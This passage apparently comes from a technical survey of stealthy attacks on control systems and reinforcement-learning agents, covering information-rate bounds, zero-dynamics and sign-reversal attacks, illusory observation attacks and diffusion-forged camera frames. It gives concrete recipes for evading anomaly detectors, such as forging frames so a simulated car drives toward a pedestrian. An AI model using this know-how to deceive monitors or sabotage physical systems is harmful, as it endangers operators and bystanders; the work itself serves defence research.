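Santi and colleagues give similar advice for a controller that sees only the states. An attacker who wants to stay hidden must use a policy close to the intended one, so the controller should consider how much harm policies close to the intended one do. It may be better to choose a slightly worse policy if the policies close to it are harmless.

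Besides swapping two actions with identical effects on the states, an attacker can escape detection forever by mixing actions so that the transition probabilities between states stay the same. If the machine also had an expensive action that always gave a good result, the attacker could use it 80% of the time and the usual substitute 20% of the time. The share of good results would still be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the cost would go up. Such attacks are impossible if no action's next-state distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Santi and colleagues find the most harmful undetectable attack by solving a separate linear program for each state.

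Finding the defender's best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Karabag and colleagues let the supervisor choose the policy that is hardest to imitate among those that still complete the supervisor's task. In their example, the supervisor can pick an action that never leads to the agent's target state, so an agent that reaches that state reveals that it did not follow the policy. In general, the supervisor's problem is not convex and can have several local optima, so their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

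Patil and colleagues study a version of the game that is easier to solve. The process runs in continuous time, and the attacker pays a price λ for each nat of information instead of having a fixed budget. The controller minimises its cost on the assumption that the attacker will respond in the best possible way. They prove that this is the same as minimising

λ ln E[ exp(cost / λ) ],

where the expected value is for normal operation. The controller can therefore prepare for the worst stealthy attack without modelling the attacker. It only has to give extra weight to costly outcomes, and it can estimate their effect by simulating the normal process.

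The same formula holds for a single step of the machine. Let the cost be 1 minus the reward, and let λ = 1.23, the value at which the attacker does best by substituting on a quarter of steps. Without the attacker, the slow setting has a higher cost than the normal one (0.109 against 0.100). With the attacker included, it has a lower cost (0.113 against 0.145), so the controller should choose it.

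The best attack in this game is deterministic, pushing the process by an amount that depends only on the time and the state. Evidence of the attack grows with the square of the push, so varying the push at random would add evidence without moving the process any further on average. The main weakness of the approach is that both sides must know λ, which measures how much the attacker fears detection, and a real defender has no obvious way to find it out.

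*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty with the roles reversed. The controller disturbs its own movements to mislead a hostile observer, and a likelihood-ratio term in its objective keeps the disturbances hard to detect. In simulations, an observer using sequential tests almost never detected the deception.

All of these defenders know which channel might be under attack. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) removes that knowledge for a team of agents in which some members may secretly replace their assigned actions. The defender can't see which members are compromised or what they actually do, and has to learn a safe policy while the team is working. The paper studies when the defender can identify the attack and how much performance it loses in the meantime.

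## Attacks on the control channel of a noisy linear system

Levels, temperatures and speeds vary continuously, so engineers often describe a plant with a linear system instead of a list of states:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ,

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ.

Here xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ is the command, yₖ is the measurement, wₖ is a random disturbance to the process, and vₖ is a random sensor error. The matrix A describes how the state carries over to the next step, B describes how commands change the state, and C describes how the measurement depends on the state.

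An example is a tank whose water level should stay constant. Each minute the pump changes the level by uₖ centimetres, rain and leaks change it by a random amount with variance 1, and the gauge has a random error with variance 2. A, B and C all equal 1.

### The Kalman filter and its innovations

The controller sees only the gauge, so it has to estimate the level. A Kalman filter does this by predicting each measurement and then correcting itself by a fixed share of the innovation, the difference between the measurement and the prediction. For the tank, the best share is one half:

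x̂ₖ₊₁ = x̂ₖ + uₖ + ½ (yₖ − x̂ₖ).

With a larger share, the filter's estimate would follow the gauge's errors too closely, and with a smaller one it would respond too slowly to real changes. At the chosen share, the prediction of the level has an error variance of 2. The innovation also contains the gauge's error, so its variance is 4. In normal operation with Gaussian noise, the innovations are independent and have a mean of zero. They contain all the evidence in the measurements, because the victim can reconstruct the measurements from the innovations and the commands.

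Suppose an attacker secretly pumps out an extra centimetre. The filter's next prediction uses the ordered amount, so it is a centimetre too high and the next innovation is a centimetre lower on average. The filter corrects half of its error at each step, so the following innovations are lower on average by ½ cm, ¼ cm and so on. Any test for the attack has to detect these shifts in innovations that normally have a standard deviation of 2 cm.

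### The largest error at a given information rate

Bai and colleagues calculate how much damage an attacker can do this way. They assume the attacker can replace every command and knows the original command, the matrices and the noise variances. The attacker may also know the state or past measurements, but can't foresee the noise. The sensors are not compromised, and the controller may use any control law.

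Damage here is the long-run mean squared error of the predicted measurements, excluding sensor noise, divided by the normal variance of the innovations. For the tank in normal operation, it is 2/4 = 0.5. It measures how wrong the controller's estimate of the plant is, not how badly the plant runs.

For a system with one output, an attack whose information rate is at most ε can add at most d(ε) − 1 to this error, where d(x) is the largest solution of

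d = 2x + 1 + ln d.

The number d(ε) is also the factor by which the variance of the innovations may grow. With N outputs, the added error is at most N (d(ε/N) − 1).

The proof begins by relating damage to the innovations, which the victim can observe. The attacker can't foresee the sensor's error, so the variance of an innovation is always the variance of the prediction error plus that of the sensor's error. Any increase in the variance of the prediction error therefore increases the variance of the innovation by the same amount.

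The last step is to find the least detectable innovations whose average variance is d times the normal one. Because normal innovations are Gaussian, the KL divergence from them depends only on the variance of the attacked innovations and on their entropy, a measure of randomness. For a given average variance, the divergence is smallest when the entropy is greatest, which happens when the innovations are independent and Gaussian and all have the same variance. The information rate is then ½(d − 1 − ln d), and setting this equal to ε gives the equation for d.

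| Information rate ε | Growth in innovation variance | Approximation 2√ε | Standard deviation of the tank's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.41 cm |
| 0.001 | 6.5% | 6.3% | 1.50 cm |
| 0.01 | 21% | 20% | 1.69 cm |
| 0.1 | 77% | 63% | 2.26 cm |
| 1 | 351% | 200% | 4.00 cm |
| 10 | 2,319% | 632% | 9.73 cm |

The approximation comes from writing d = 1 + t. For small t, ln(1 + t) is close to t − t²/2, so the information rate is about t²/4 and t is about 2√ε. To cut the possible damage per step by a factor of ten, a defender must therefore be able to detect attacks with a hundredth of the information rate.

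Randomness lets a weak attack do more damage for the same level of stealth. If the attacker instead shifts every innovation by the same amount, the added squared error is only 2ε. At ε = 0.01, that is 0.02, compared with 0.21 for the random attack. The victim can detect a constant shift by averaging the innovations, but extra variance doesn't change the average and only makes large innovations slightly more common.

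The advantage of a weak attack is even greater when damage is totaled over the whole attack. If the victim runs a CUSUM test with an M of a million steps, the formulas for Brownian noise, which suit weak attacks, give a detection delay of about 820 steps at ε = 0.01 and 5,900 at ε = 0.001. The weaker attack does less than a third of the damage per step but more than twice as much in total before the alarm.

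For large ε, the attacker's noise is much larger than the plant's own. The logarithm then hardly matters, and each additional nat of evidence allows about two more units of damage. This range is of little use to an attacker, since at 10 nats per step most detectors would raise an alarm within a step or two.

Bai and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for every ε-stealthy attack. Such an attack can have an information rate above ε if its data are not ergodic, as in the example of the plant with two modes. The bound is correct for attacks whose information rate is at most ε.

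### Reaching the bound

An attacker who wants to reach the bound has to make the innovations independent as well as Gaussian. For the tank, the attacker draws independent random numbers ζ₁, ζ₂, … with variance 4(d − 1) and adds

ζₖ₊₁ − ½ ζₖ

to the command at step k. The second term cancels what remains of the previous push, so the disturbance in each innovation is a fresh random number. At ε = 0.01, these additions have a standard deviation of about 1 cm, as large as the natural disturbance. If the attacker left out the second term, neighbouring innovations would be correlated, and for a small budget the attack could do about 23% less damage.

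The attacker must know the original command to add to it, but gains nothing from seeing the state or the measurements. So hiding the sensor data from an attacker who already has the commands and a model of the plant would not lower the bound.

Bai and colleagues prove that this construction reaches the bound whenever the system is right-invertible, meaning that commands can make the measurements follow any chosen sequence. This requires at least as many commands as measurements. A tank with one pump and two gauges is not right-invertible, because the pump always moves both readings together. At ε = 0.01, the bound for two measurements is 0.296, but the attacker can add only 0.214.

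For more complicated systems of this kind, the exact maximum damage is unknown. Bai and colleagues offer an attack that combines feedback with random noise. The feedback removes as much of the correlation between innovations as it can. They then choose the noise so that the innovations' covariance is close to a multiple of the normal one, and scale it to meet the limit on the information rate. The damage from this attack is a lower bound on the maximum.

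They test the results on two simulated systems, both with a disturbance variance of 0.5 and a sensor noise variance of 1. The right-invertible one has four state variables, two commands and two measurements. Its damage curve becomes almost straight for large ε, and at ε = 1 the formula gives an added error of 4.29. The other has five state variables, two commands and three measurements, and the heuristic attack on it comes fairly close to the upper bound.

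### Perfect stealth without damage

At ε = 0, d equals 1 and the added error is zero, so a strictly stealthy attack does no damage in this model. The result depends on several premises.

The attacker must not be able to predict the noise. Otherwise, the attacker could choose each push to reverse the sign of the innovation. The innovations would have exactly the same distribution as without an attack, but the error variance of the tank's prediction would rise from 2 to 10. Unpredictable sensor noise prevents this.

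The sensor data must also be authentic, since an attacker who can falsify the innovations can reverse their signs directly. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (2020) studies which linear change to the innovations does the most damage, including when the attack must be strictly stealthy.

Finally, the system must have no invariant zeros. An invariant zero is a factor by which commands can multiply part of the state at each step without changing any measurement. If its magnitude exceeds 1, that part of the state grows without limit.

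The theory of Bai and colleagues assumes that the system has no invariant zeros, but with the matrices they give, the first of the two simulated systems has them at 1 and 3.5. One sensor reads the third state variable multiplied by two, and the other reads the sum of the second and fourth. An attack that shifts the four state variables by −2, −⅔, 0 and ⅔ therefore leaves both readings unchanged. If the attacker then adds −3 to the first command and 1 to the second, all four shifts become 3.5 times as large, and the readings still don't change. The attacker can repeat this indefinitely, multiplying the additions by 3.5 each time.

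The attacker must first push the state in the right direction, which affects the readings, but the push can be tiny. A shift a thousandth the size of the noise grows about 276,000-fold in ten steps. The bound still holds for this system because it concerns only errors in the predicted measurements, which stay small while the state diverges.

Without noise, the attacker can avoid detection only through hidden motion of this kind, because any unexplained change in a reading would prove an attack. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) shows that when the operator does not know the starting state, undetectable attacks exist exactly when the system has invariant zeros. With noise, the attacker can still use hidden motion, but can also make small changes within the normal variation. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*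 (2026) describes the hidden-motion attacks, called "zero-dynamics" attacks, as perfectly stealthy against detectors that compare measurements with predictions.

Adding sensors can help prevent zero-dynamics attacks. According to *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024), which studies the sideways motion of a car, these attacks are impossible if the system is strongly observable, meaning that the measurements determine the state even when some inputs are unknown. In the four-variable example, a sensor on the first state variable would be enough. *Geometrical Characterization of Sensor Placement for Cone-Invariant and Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) treats sensor placement as a defence against these attacks.

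### Damage to the state itself

The owner of a tank usually cares about the level more than about predictions of it. Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, measure damage as the mean squared change in the state of a stable one-dimensional process. They find that the worst attack is again Gaussian noise, but its successive values are correlated. If S(ω) is the normal power spectrum of the measurements, which shows how much of their variance lies at each frequency ω, the attack should contribute

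ζ S(ω)² / (1 − ζ S(ω)),

where the budget now determines the constant ζ. The attack puts most of its power at the frequencies where the measurements already vary most.

This makes slow processes more vulnerable. If 90% of each deviation carries over to the next step and the sensor is exact, a small budget allows about three times as much extra variance, relative to normal, as for a process without memory. To design the attack, the attacker needs to know only the spectrum of the measurements and how they respond to commands. Fang and Zhu point out that an attacker can estimate both from data.

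Russo and Proutiere study a victim who sees the state exactly and uses a fixed linear rule, u = Kx. The attacker adds an amount ū to the command, which may depend on the state. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker places a weight β on the squared size of the state and minimises

information rate − β × E[ |x|² ].

Russo and Proutiere compare a deterministic attack, which adds an amount that depends only on the state, with a Gaussian attack, which also adds random noise. The Gaussian attack always does better. They consider only these two kinds because they find no closed-form solution to the general problem. However, the entropy argument in Bai and colleagues' proof shows that no other distribution can beat a Gaussian here either.

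The benefit of randomness depends on the process. Suppose half of each deviation from target carries over to the next step, and the disturbances have variance 1. Without an attack, the state has a variance of 1.33. At an information rate of 0.123 nats per step, the best deterministic attack raises this to 2.76 and the best Gaussian attack to 3.12. Fang and Zhu's formula also gives 3.12. Their attack and the best Gaussian attack produce measurements with exactly the same distribution, although only one of them responds to the state.

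The gap is wider if the controller removes each deviation completely in one step. At the same information rate, the deterministic attack adds 0.25 to a normal variance of 1, while the Gaussian attack adds 0.87.

The attacker's problem has a solution only if β is below a critical value. For a one-dimensional process one can find that value directly. Let ℓ be the share of a deviation x that carries over to the next step, and let σ² be the variance of the disturbance. A push of (1 − ℓ)x at every step is just enough to stop deviations from dying out, and it gives the victim (1 − ℓ)²x²/(2σ²) nats of evidence. The critical weight is therefore

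β* = (1 − ℓ)² / (2σ²).

An attacker who weights damage above a critical value always gains by making the process more unstable, however much evidence of the attack this leaves. For ℓ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the critical weight is 0.125. It rises to 0.5 if the controller removes each deviation in one step, so a controller that corrects errors quickly makes destabilising the plant less worthwhile for an attacker.

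Russo and Proutiere's example is a two-dimensional system whose controller leaves at most about 13% of a deviation in its slower mode. They find a critical weight of about 0.373, close to the 0.375 that the one-dimensional formula gives for that mode if the disturbance has variance 1. They simulate attacks with weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, each starting after 25 rounds. As the weight approaches the critical value, the attacked system nears instability, and the size of the state and the information rate rise.

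### When the attacker sees only the measurements

Zhou and Hu study a linear system whose state neither the attacker nor the victim can see. The attacker can push the state and bias the sensor, and must balance the damage against the expected log-likelihood ratio of the innovations. This ratio depends on the sum of the sensor bias and the effect of the pushes on the victim's prediction, so the attacker can remove all evidence of the attack by subtracting that effect from the readings.

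With both channels, the attacker could thus do unlimited damage without leaving any evidence. Zhou and Hu add a penalty for large pushes, without which the problem has no solution. They justify it by arguing that interfering with a physical process is more expensive than falsifying a sensor. The maximum damage depends on this penalty as well as on the detector, so a defender would have to know how expensive pushes are for the attacker before using the result to set a safety margin.

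They also find that pushes alone can escape detection, while a predetermined sensor bias alone always changes the innovations. They conclude that attacks on the state are inherently stealthier. But pushes alone can escape detection only if part of the state is hidden from the sensors. In their one-dimensional example, the sensor measures the state directly, so any push alone would change the innovations.

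The attacker can fix the attack in advance or adapt it to the measurements. In the one-dimensional simulations, both attacks visibly moved the true state while the victim's estimate barely changed, and the adaptive attack did more damage. Both outperformed a random attack and a sine wave, but neither of those was designed to be stealthy. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how the method would fare against other well-designed attacks.

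As in Russo and Proutiere's problem, an optimal attack may not exist if the attacker puts too much weight on damage. Here a larger weight may shorten the period over which the equations for the optimal attack have a solution.

Zhou and Hu then let a defender adjust the controller with full knowledge of the last attack, after which the attacker designs a new attack. Despite this knowledge, both the size of the attack and the victim's cost kept rising over repeated rounds.

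### Nonlinear systems

For a nonlinear system there is usually no formula for the best attack, but the attacker can calculate it by simulation. Patil and colleagues do this for an attacker who faces a penalty of λ per nat. From the current state, the attacker simulates normal operation thousands of times and weights each run by exp(loss / λ), where loss is the victim's loss in that run, so runs that happen to go badly for the victim count most. The best push is the weighted average of the first random disturbance in these runs, which in effect steers the system towards the accidents most likely to happen by chance.

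Patil and colleagues test this in simulation on a unicycle that has to avoid an unsafe area and a car that has to stay on the road. They use 10,000 simulated runs to choose the pushes. None of the 100 sample paths they show for each vehicle fails without an attack, but some fail under attack, and more do when λ is low. A controller designed for the worst attack keeps the unicycle out of the unsafe area and the car on the road.

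The best push in their model is deterministic, which differs from the results for linear systems because of how often the victim measures. Suppose the attacker may give the victim at most 0.01 nats of evidence per second. The attacker can then increase the noise variance by 21% if the victim measures once per second, by only 2% if it measures 100 times per second, and not at all if it measures continuously. A steady push gives the same evidence per second however often the victim measures, so it becomes the better choice as measurements become more frequent. A defender can therefore make random attacks much less effective by sampling faster, as long as the sensor's errors remain independent between samples.

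The method assumes that the controller sees the whole state and can monitor the disturbances. The defence also requires the noise to be strong only in directions where control input is lightly penalized. Patil and colleagues leave partial observation to future work, and Zhou and Hu leave nonlinear dynamics to future work, so neither method covers a nonlinear plant with incomplete measurements.

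## Attacks on observations

An attacker on the observation channel can falsify the measurements that the victim uses to detect attacks. A careful attacker can make the false measurements consistent with the victim's model, its commands and each other. Attacks on only the control channel are easier to observe because the measurements still reflect their effects.

The victim's policy relies on observing the true state, which the attack hides. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that any fixed attack turns the victim's decision problem into a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the victim receives only signals related to the state. The attacker may base each report on everything that has happened so far, so the hidden state has to include the whole record of true states, commands and reports. Because this record grows with every step, finding the victim's best policy over a long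 horizon is intractable even if the victim knows how the attacker chooses the reports.

### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the attack with a process that lasts one step. It starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. The victim sees a report of the state and chooses between two actions, and the episode ends with a reward. The returns they give fit a reward of 2 for the right action in the first state, 0.5 for the right action in the second, and nothing for a wrong action. Without an attack, the victim earns

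1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1.

An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to zero. But the victim then receives reports of the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and it can notice this change over many episodes.

To avoid this, the attacker can always misreport the first state and misreport the second state half the time. Every report of the first state is then false, but these reports still occur with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as in normal operation. The victim chooses correctly only when the process is in the second state and the report is true, so it earns 2/3 × 1/2 × 0.5 = 1/6. No attack that preserves the normal report frequencies can reduce the return further.

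| Attack | Reports of the first state | Victim's return | KL divergence per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1 | 0 |
| Second state misreported 50% of the time | 33% | 0.167 | 0 |
| Second state misreported 60% of the time | 40% | 0.133 | 0.009 |
| Second state always misreported | 67% | 0 | 0.231 |

In the last three rows, the attacker always misreports the first state.

If the attacker always lies, each report of the first state adds 0.693 to the CUSUM statistic and each report of the second subtracts 0.693. With a threshold of 5.5, the mean time to false alarm is 1,506 episodes, and the test detects the attack after 21 episodes on average, by which time the victim has lost 21 units of reward. The undetectable attack reduces the victim's reward by 0.83 per episode but never has to stop, so its total damage is greater from the 26th episode on.

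An attacker who needs only one episode has less reason to be careful. If the victim raises an alarm at every report of the first state, it catches two-thirds of the attacks in which the attacker always lies, but also raises a false alarm in a third of normal episodes.

If the victim knew that the undetectable attack was running, it could protect itself by doing the opposite of what each report suggests, which would earn 5/6. The same policy would earn nothing in normal operation, and the victim cannot tell from the reports whether it is under attack. The safe choice is to ignore the reports and always take the action that suits the first state. This earns 2/3 with or without an attack, a third less than the normal return.

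The example also depends on the victim not seeing its reward. In normal operation the victim always chooses correctly, so a single reward of zero would reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim has no independent reward signal once it is in use, and they note that many real rewards arrive too late to help. Where an operator can measure results independently, such as by weighing the finished product, doing so may be more useful than a better test on the reports.

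### Why perfect stealth still does damage

Bai and colleagues proved that a strictly stealthy attack on the control channel of their linear system does no damage. Their proof relies on measurements that the attacker has not altered, which tie the variance of the innovations to that of the prediction error.

An attacker who forges measurements breaks this connection. Suppose the tank's gauge sends its innovations to a remote display, which runs its own copy of the estimate, and the attacker reverses the sign of each one. The display then subtracts half of each innovation instead of adding it, so the gap between its estimate and the estimate without the attack changes by a full innovation every minute. The variance of the gap grows by 4 cm² per minute, and after an hour its standard deviation is 15.5 cm. If the noise is Gaussian, reversing the signs does not change the distribution of the innovations,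 so the display cannot detect the attack from them.

The error stays bounded if the effects of past deviations fade over time. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* proves that reversing every sign is the worst strictly stealthy linear attack on a stable one-dimensional process, and gives a formula for the damage. If the tank kept 90% of each deviation from one minute to the next, with the same noise, the variance of the prediction error would settle at about nine times its normal value.

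Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation*, study an attacker who can alter only a fraction of the transmissions and knows neither the process nor the noise distribution. When the innovations' signs are random, the damage is proportional to the share of the innovations' total squared size that the attacker reverses, so it is best to reverse the largest ones. To alter 10% of transmissions, the attacker can record 99 innovations, rank them from smallest to largest, and then reverse every later one that is larger than the 90th. With Gaussian noise, the largest 10% of innovations account for 44% of the total squared size, so this attack does 44% of the damage of reversing every innovation.

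This is easy because the link carries innovations; if it carried raw measurements, the attacker would have to run a filter to work out what to reverse. When the noise is not Gaussian, a detector can test for an imbalance of signs as well as for correlation. A test of the fourth moment, which reflects how often extreme values occur, can detect an attacker who replaces non-Gaussian innovations with Gaussian noise of the same variance, but it cannot detect a change of sign. If the noise is Gaussian, the victim needs evidence from another source.

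The trade-off between stealth and damage therefore starts from a different point on each channel. In the linear system, an information rate of ε lets an attacker on the control channel raise the variance of the innovations by about 2√ε times its normal value, starting from zero at ε = 0. In the one-step example, a small budget of ε nats per episode lowers the victim's return to about 1/6 − √ε/3. The added damage again grows with √ε, but in this example the attacker can do five-sixths of the possible damage even at ε = 0, so a better detector can prevent only the remaining sixth.

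The contrast has exceptions, such as the machine's extra fuel on the control channel and, on the observation channel, a victim that ignores its reports.

### Learning an attack within a budget

In the one-step example, one can find the best attack by hand. For larger processes, Franzmeyer and colleagues train a neural network to choose the false observations, and put a price λ on detectability. The network minimises

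victim's return + λ (KL − ε),

where KL is the divergence between the victim's normal and attacked trajectories and ε is the budget. After each round of training, the price changes:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (KL − ε)),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. If the attack exceeds its budget, detectability becomes more expensive and the network learns to be more careful. If the attack is below budget, the price falls and the network can afford more damage.

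On the one-step example, where the divergence could be calculated exactly, the learned attacks kept it just within the budget. The paper gives a divergence of about 0.11 for the attack that always lies, about half the 0.231 nats calculated from the report frequencies. The difference may come from averaging over the two possible reports instead of summing.

The divergence is much harder to calculate for a long episode, because many true histories can produce the same sequence of reports. Franzmeyer and colleagues derive an upper bound that they can estimate from samples. In the larger experiments, they use a simpler substitute, the squared distance between each reported observation and the one that the laws of motion predict from the previous report and the victim's action, averaged over the last 50 steps. They also adjust the budget to the sensitivity of the detector in each task. The results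 therefore show how well these attacks evade one detector, but provide little evidence about their actual KL divergence. The physics in these simulations is deterministic apart from the starting position, so a victim with an exact simulator and exact sensors could notice even small inconsistencies.

A perfect illusory attack has no such inconsistencies. The attacker reflects the true starting position about the centre of its distribution and reports the result, which is an equally likely start. From then on, the attacker simulates a process that responds to the victim's actions, and reports the simulated state. The victim controls the simulation competently, while the real process receives commands meant for the simulation.

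### Experiments on simulated robots

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested these attacks on four standard control tasks. In CartPole the victim balances a pole on a cart, in Pendulum it holds a pendulum upright, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper it moves a simulated legged robot forward. They trained each victim for a million steps without attacks and then froze its policy. The detector learned to predict normal motion and scored each new observation by how unusual it was. A CUSUM test added up these scores, with settings that produced a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes.

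The table gives the victim's average return and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The size-limited attack is a neural network trained only to do damage. This attack and the ε-illusory attack could change an observation by at most 0.2, on a scale where the largest normal value is 1. The perfect illusory attack could change one by at most 1.

| Task | No attack | Size-limited attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
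|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The ε-illusory attack did between 66% and almost 100% as much damage as the size-limited attack, and the detector flagged it about as rarely as it flagged normal operation, or even less often. The perfect illusory attack did little harm in Hopper. Its mirrored start guarantees stealth but was not chosen to maximize damage.

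Even small changes could be detected. In CartPole, a simpler attack with a size limit of 0.05 reduced the return only from 500 to 485, but the detector flagged it in 87% of episodes.

In the HalfCheetah row, the detector flagged none of the 100 attacked episodes. Normal operation sets off a false alarm in 3.1% of episodes, so 100 normal episodes in a row would pass without one only about 4% of the time. This suggests that the attack makes scores lower than they are in normal operation. A second test for unusually low scores might catch it over many episodes, although the attacker could respond by adding some noise. The test would not catch a perfect illusory attack, whose scores have the same distribution as in normal operation.

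Franzmeyer and colleagues combine damage and stealth in one score by counting the damage as zero in every episode that the detector flags. This is too generous to the defender because it makes detectable attacks look nearly harmless. The size-limited attack makes the pole fall after about nine steps, and the detection rates do not show whether the alarm came before or after the fall. Comparing the damage done before the alarm would be more informative.

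The victim can also be made more robust. Averaging the policy's response over randomly disturbed observations improved performance under attack by 61% when the attacker's changes were limited to a size of 0.05, but by only 15% when the limit was 0.2. Training the victim against an attacker improved performance by 10% at the lower limit and 8% at the higher one. Robust training is therefore unlikely to replace detection when the attacker can make large changes.

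Finally, ten graduate students watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They answered "no" for 34% of the normal videos and 32% of the ε-illusory ones, but for 81% with the size-limited attack and 83% with the simpler attack, both of which ignored the laws of motion. The study is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the normal and ε-illusory videos. Participants also misjudged a third of the normal videos, so fooling them was not a demanding test.

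### Realistic false images

If the victim sees through a camera, the attacker has to forge whole images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to images, and that attacks with a limit on each pixel's change seldom alter what the image means. For example, an image of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian after faint noise is added. Recent defences can remove such noise before the victim chooses an action.

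The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates an image by removing noise from it step by step. The model is trained on normal recordings to produce the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. As it generates a frame during an attack, one signal steers the image towards frames that make the victim choose a bad action, and another keeps the image realistic. The attacker needs to see the true state and know the victim's policy.

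SHIFT comes in two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history, so most of the scene stays correct. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the frames it has already shown the victim. Both can make a victim driving a car continue toward a pedestrian at a crossing. SHIFT-O might delete the pedestrian, and SHIFT-I might show the car already on the far side of the crossing.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and a driving simulator. The next table shows scores in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, for a victim with one of the strongest defences, which uses a diffusion model to clean its images. An undefended victim normally scores 34.1. PGD, MinBest and PA-AD are methods of choosing small pixel changes, and the fractions are the largest change allowed, relative to the full brightness range.

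| Attack | Victim's score | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | missed it |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | flagged it |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 30.2 | flagged it |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 29.4 | flagged it |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | missed it |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | flagged it |
| PA-AD with changes linked over time, 15/255 | 28.5 | flagged it |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 | missed it |
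| Shifting the image slightly | 26.8 | missed it |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | missed it |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | missed it |

Both detectors used the Wasserstein distance between successive frames, which measures how far brightness has to move to turn one frame into the next. The first detector, MAD, raised an alarm if three distances in a row exceeded the normal median by more than five times the median absolute deviation, a measure of normal spread. The second was a CUSUM test with a drift allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 3. The two detectors agreed on every attack.

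This is strong evidence that SHIFT does more damage than the older attacks and weaker evidence that it is hard to detect. Rotating every frame by one degree also went undetected, because the movement between consecutive frames stayed almost the same. A detector that misses this rotation is unlikely to detect a missing pedestrian. The results also come from a single game and show only whether each attack was detected, with no false alarm rates.

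The CUSUM settings were not very sensitive either. The raw distances averaged about 0.001, so Sun and colleagues must have rescaled them before applying an allowance of 1.5. If the unit was one standard deviation, the test is suited to detecting a shift of three standard deviations. With normally distributed data, it would raise a false alarm only once in tens of thousands of frames. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive to small, lasting shifts, but it still could not detect an attack that does not affect the distance.

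Sun and colleagues also tried DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models. On Freeway, it flagged 95% of ordinary generated frames but only about 4% of those from SHIFT-O and 5% of those from SHIFT-I. They suspect that steering the images to induce bad actions makes them look less like the model's typical output. The classifier was trained only on unsteered images, so the obvious next test is to train it on steered ones, though an attacker could then steer against the new classifier too.

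SHIFT's realism score calls for similar caution. Its images had the lowest error on a network that measures how unusual an image is, but SHIFT uses the same network to make those images realistic. A separate network would give a fairer measure.

SHIFT-O makes objects appear or vanish, so a detector that tracks each pedestrian and car from frame to frame could catch it. SHIFT-I's false frames are consistent with one another, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single true frame would expose the attack. A second camera on a separate link, even one that sends a picture only occasionally, could therefore be more useful than better analysis of the first camera's images. Delay may also reveal the attack, since generating a frame took about 0.2 seconds on the researchers' workstation.

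Limiting the attack to a quarter of the steps made SHIFT-O much weaker. Against another diffusion-based defence on Freeway, the victim's score rose from 22.0 to 31.0. SHIFT-I did no less damage under the same limit, with the score falling from 19.2 to 14.6. However, SHIFT-I still replaces the frames at the other steps to keep the false frames consistent with each other, though it doesn't steer those frames towards bad actions. The attacker therefore needs control of the camera link throughout.

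### Constant sensor biases

A much simpler attack adds the same amount to every reading. If the tank's gauge starts to read b centimetres too high, the first innovation is b centimetres higher on average, and the shift then halves at each step as the Kalman filter adjusts. The evidence adds up to only b²/6 nats, however long the attack lasts. A bias of 3 cm gives the victim 1.5 nats, and the controller then keeps the real level 3 cm too low indefinitely.

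Introducing the bias gradually leaves even less evidence. If the attacker increases the bias by 0.1 cm per minute for 100 minutes, the level ends up 10 cm too low and the victim gets about 0.5 nats of evidence. A sudden bias of 10 cm would give the victim 16.7 nats.

The filter can absorb the whole bias into its level estimate because the tank keeps any change in its level. In a process that returns to normal by itself, a constant bias usually has a lasting effect on the innovations. With several sensors, the attacker can choose a combination of biases that keeps this effect small.

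Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, simulate a bias injection attack in a building with six rooms and five temperature sensors, three of which the attacker controls. The detector combines the five innovations at each step into one squared distance from normal and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds 16.75, which happens by chance on 0.5% of steps. They compare a random bias with an optimal one, which gives the least evidence when the attack starts. Both cause similar errors in the temperature estimates. The distance stayed above the alarm level under the random bias, but under the optimal bias it exceeded that level only briefly and then stayed below it.

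Comparing the optimal bias with a single random one is a weak test, but the result probably understates the danger because Dong and Teixeira chose the optimal bias for its stealth at the first step. An attacker who planned for the long run could choose a bias that leaves even less evidence later.

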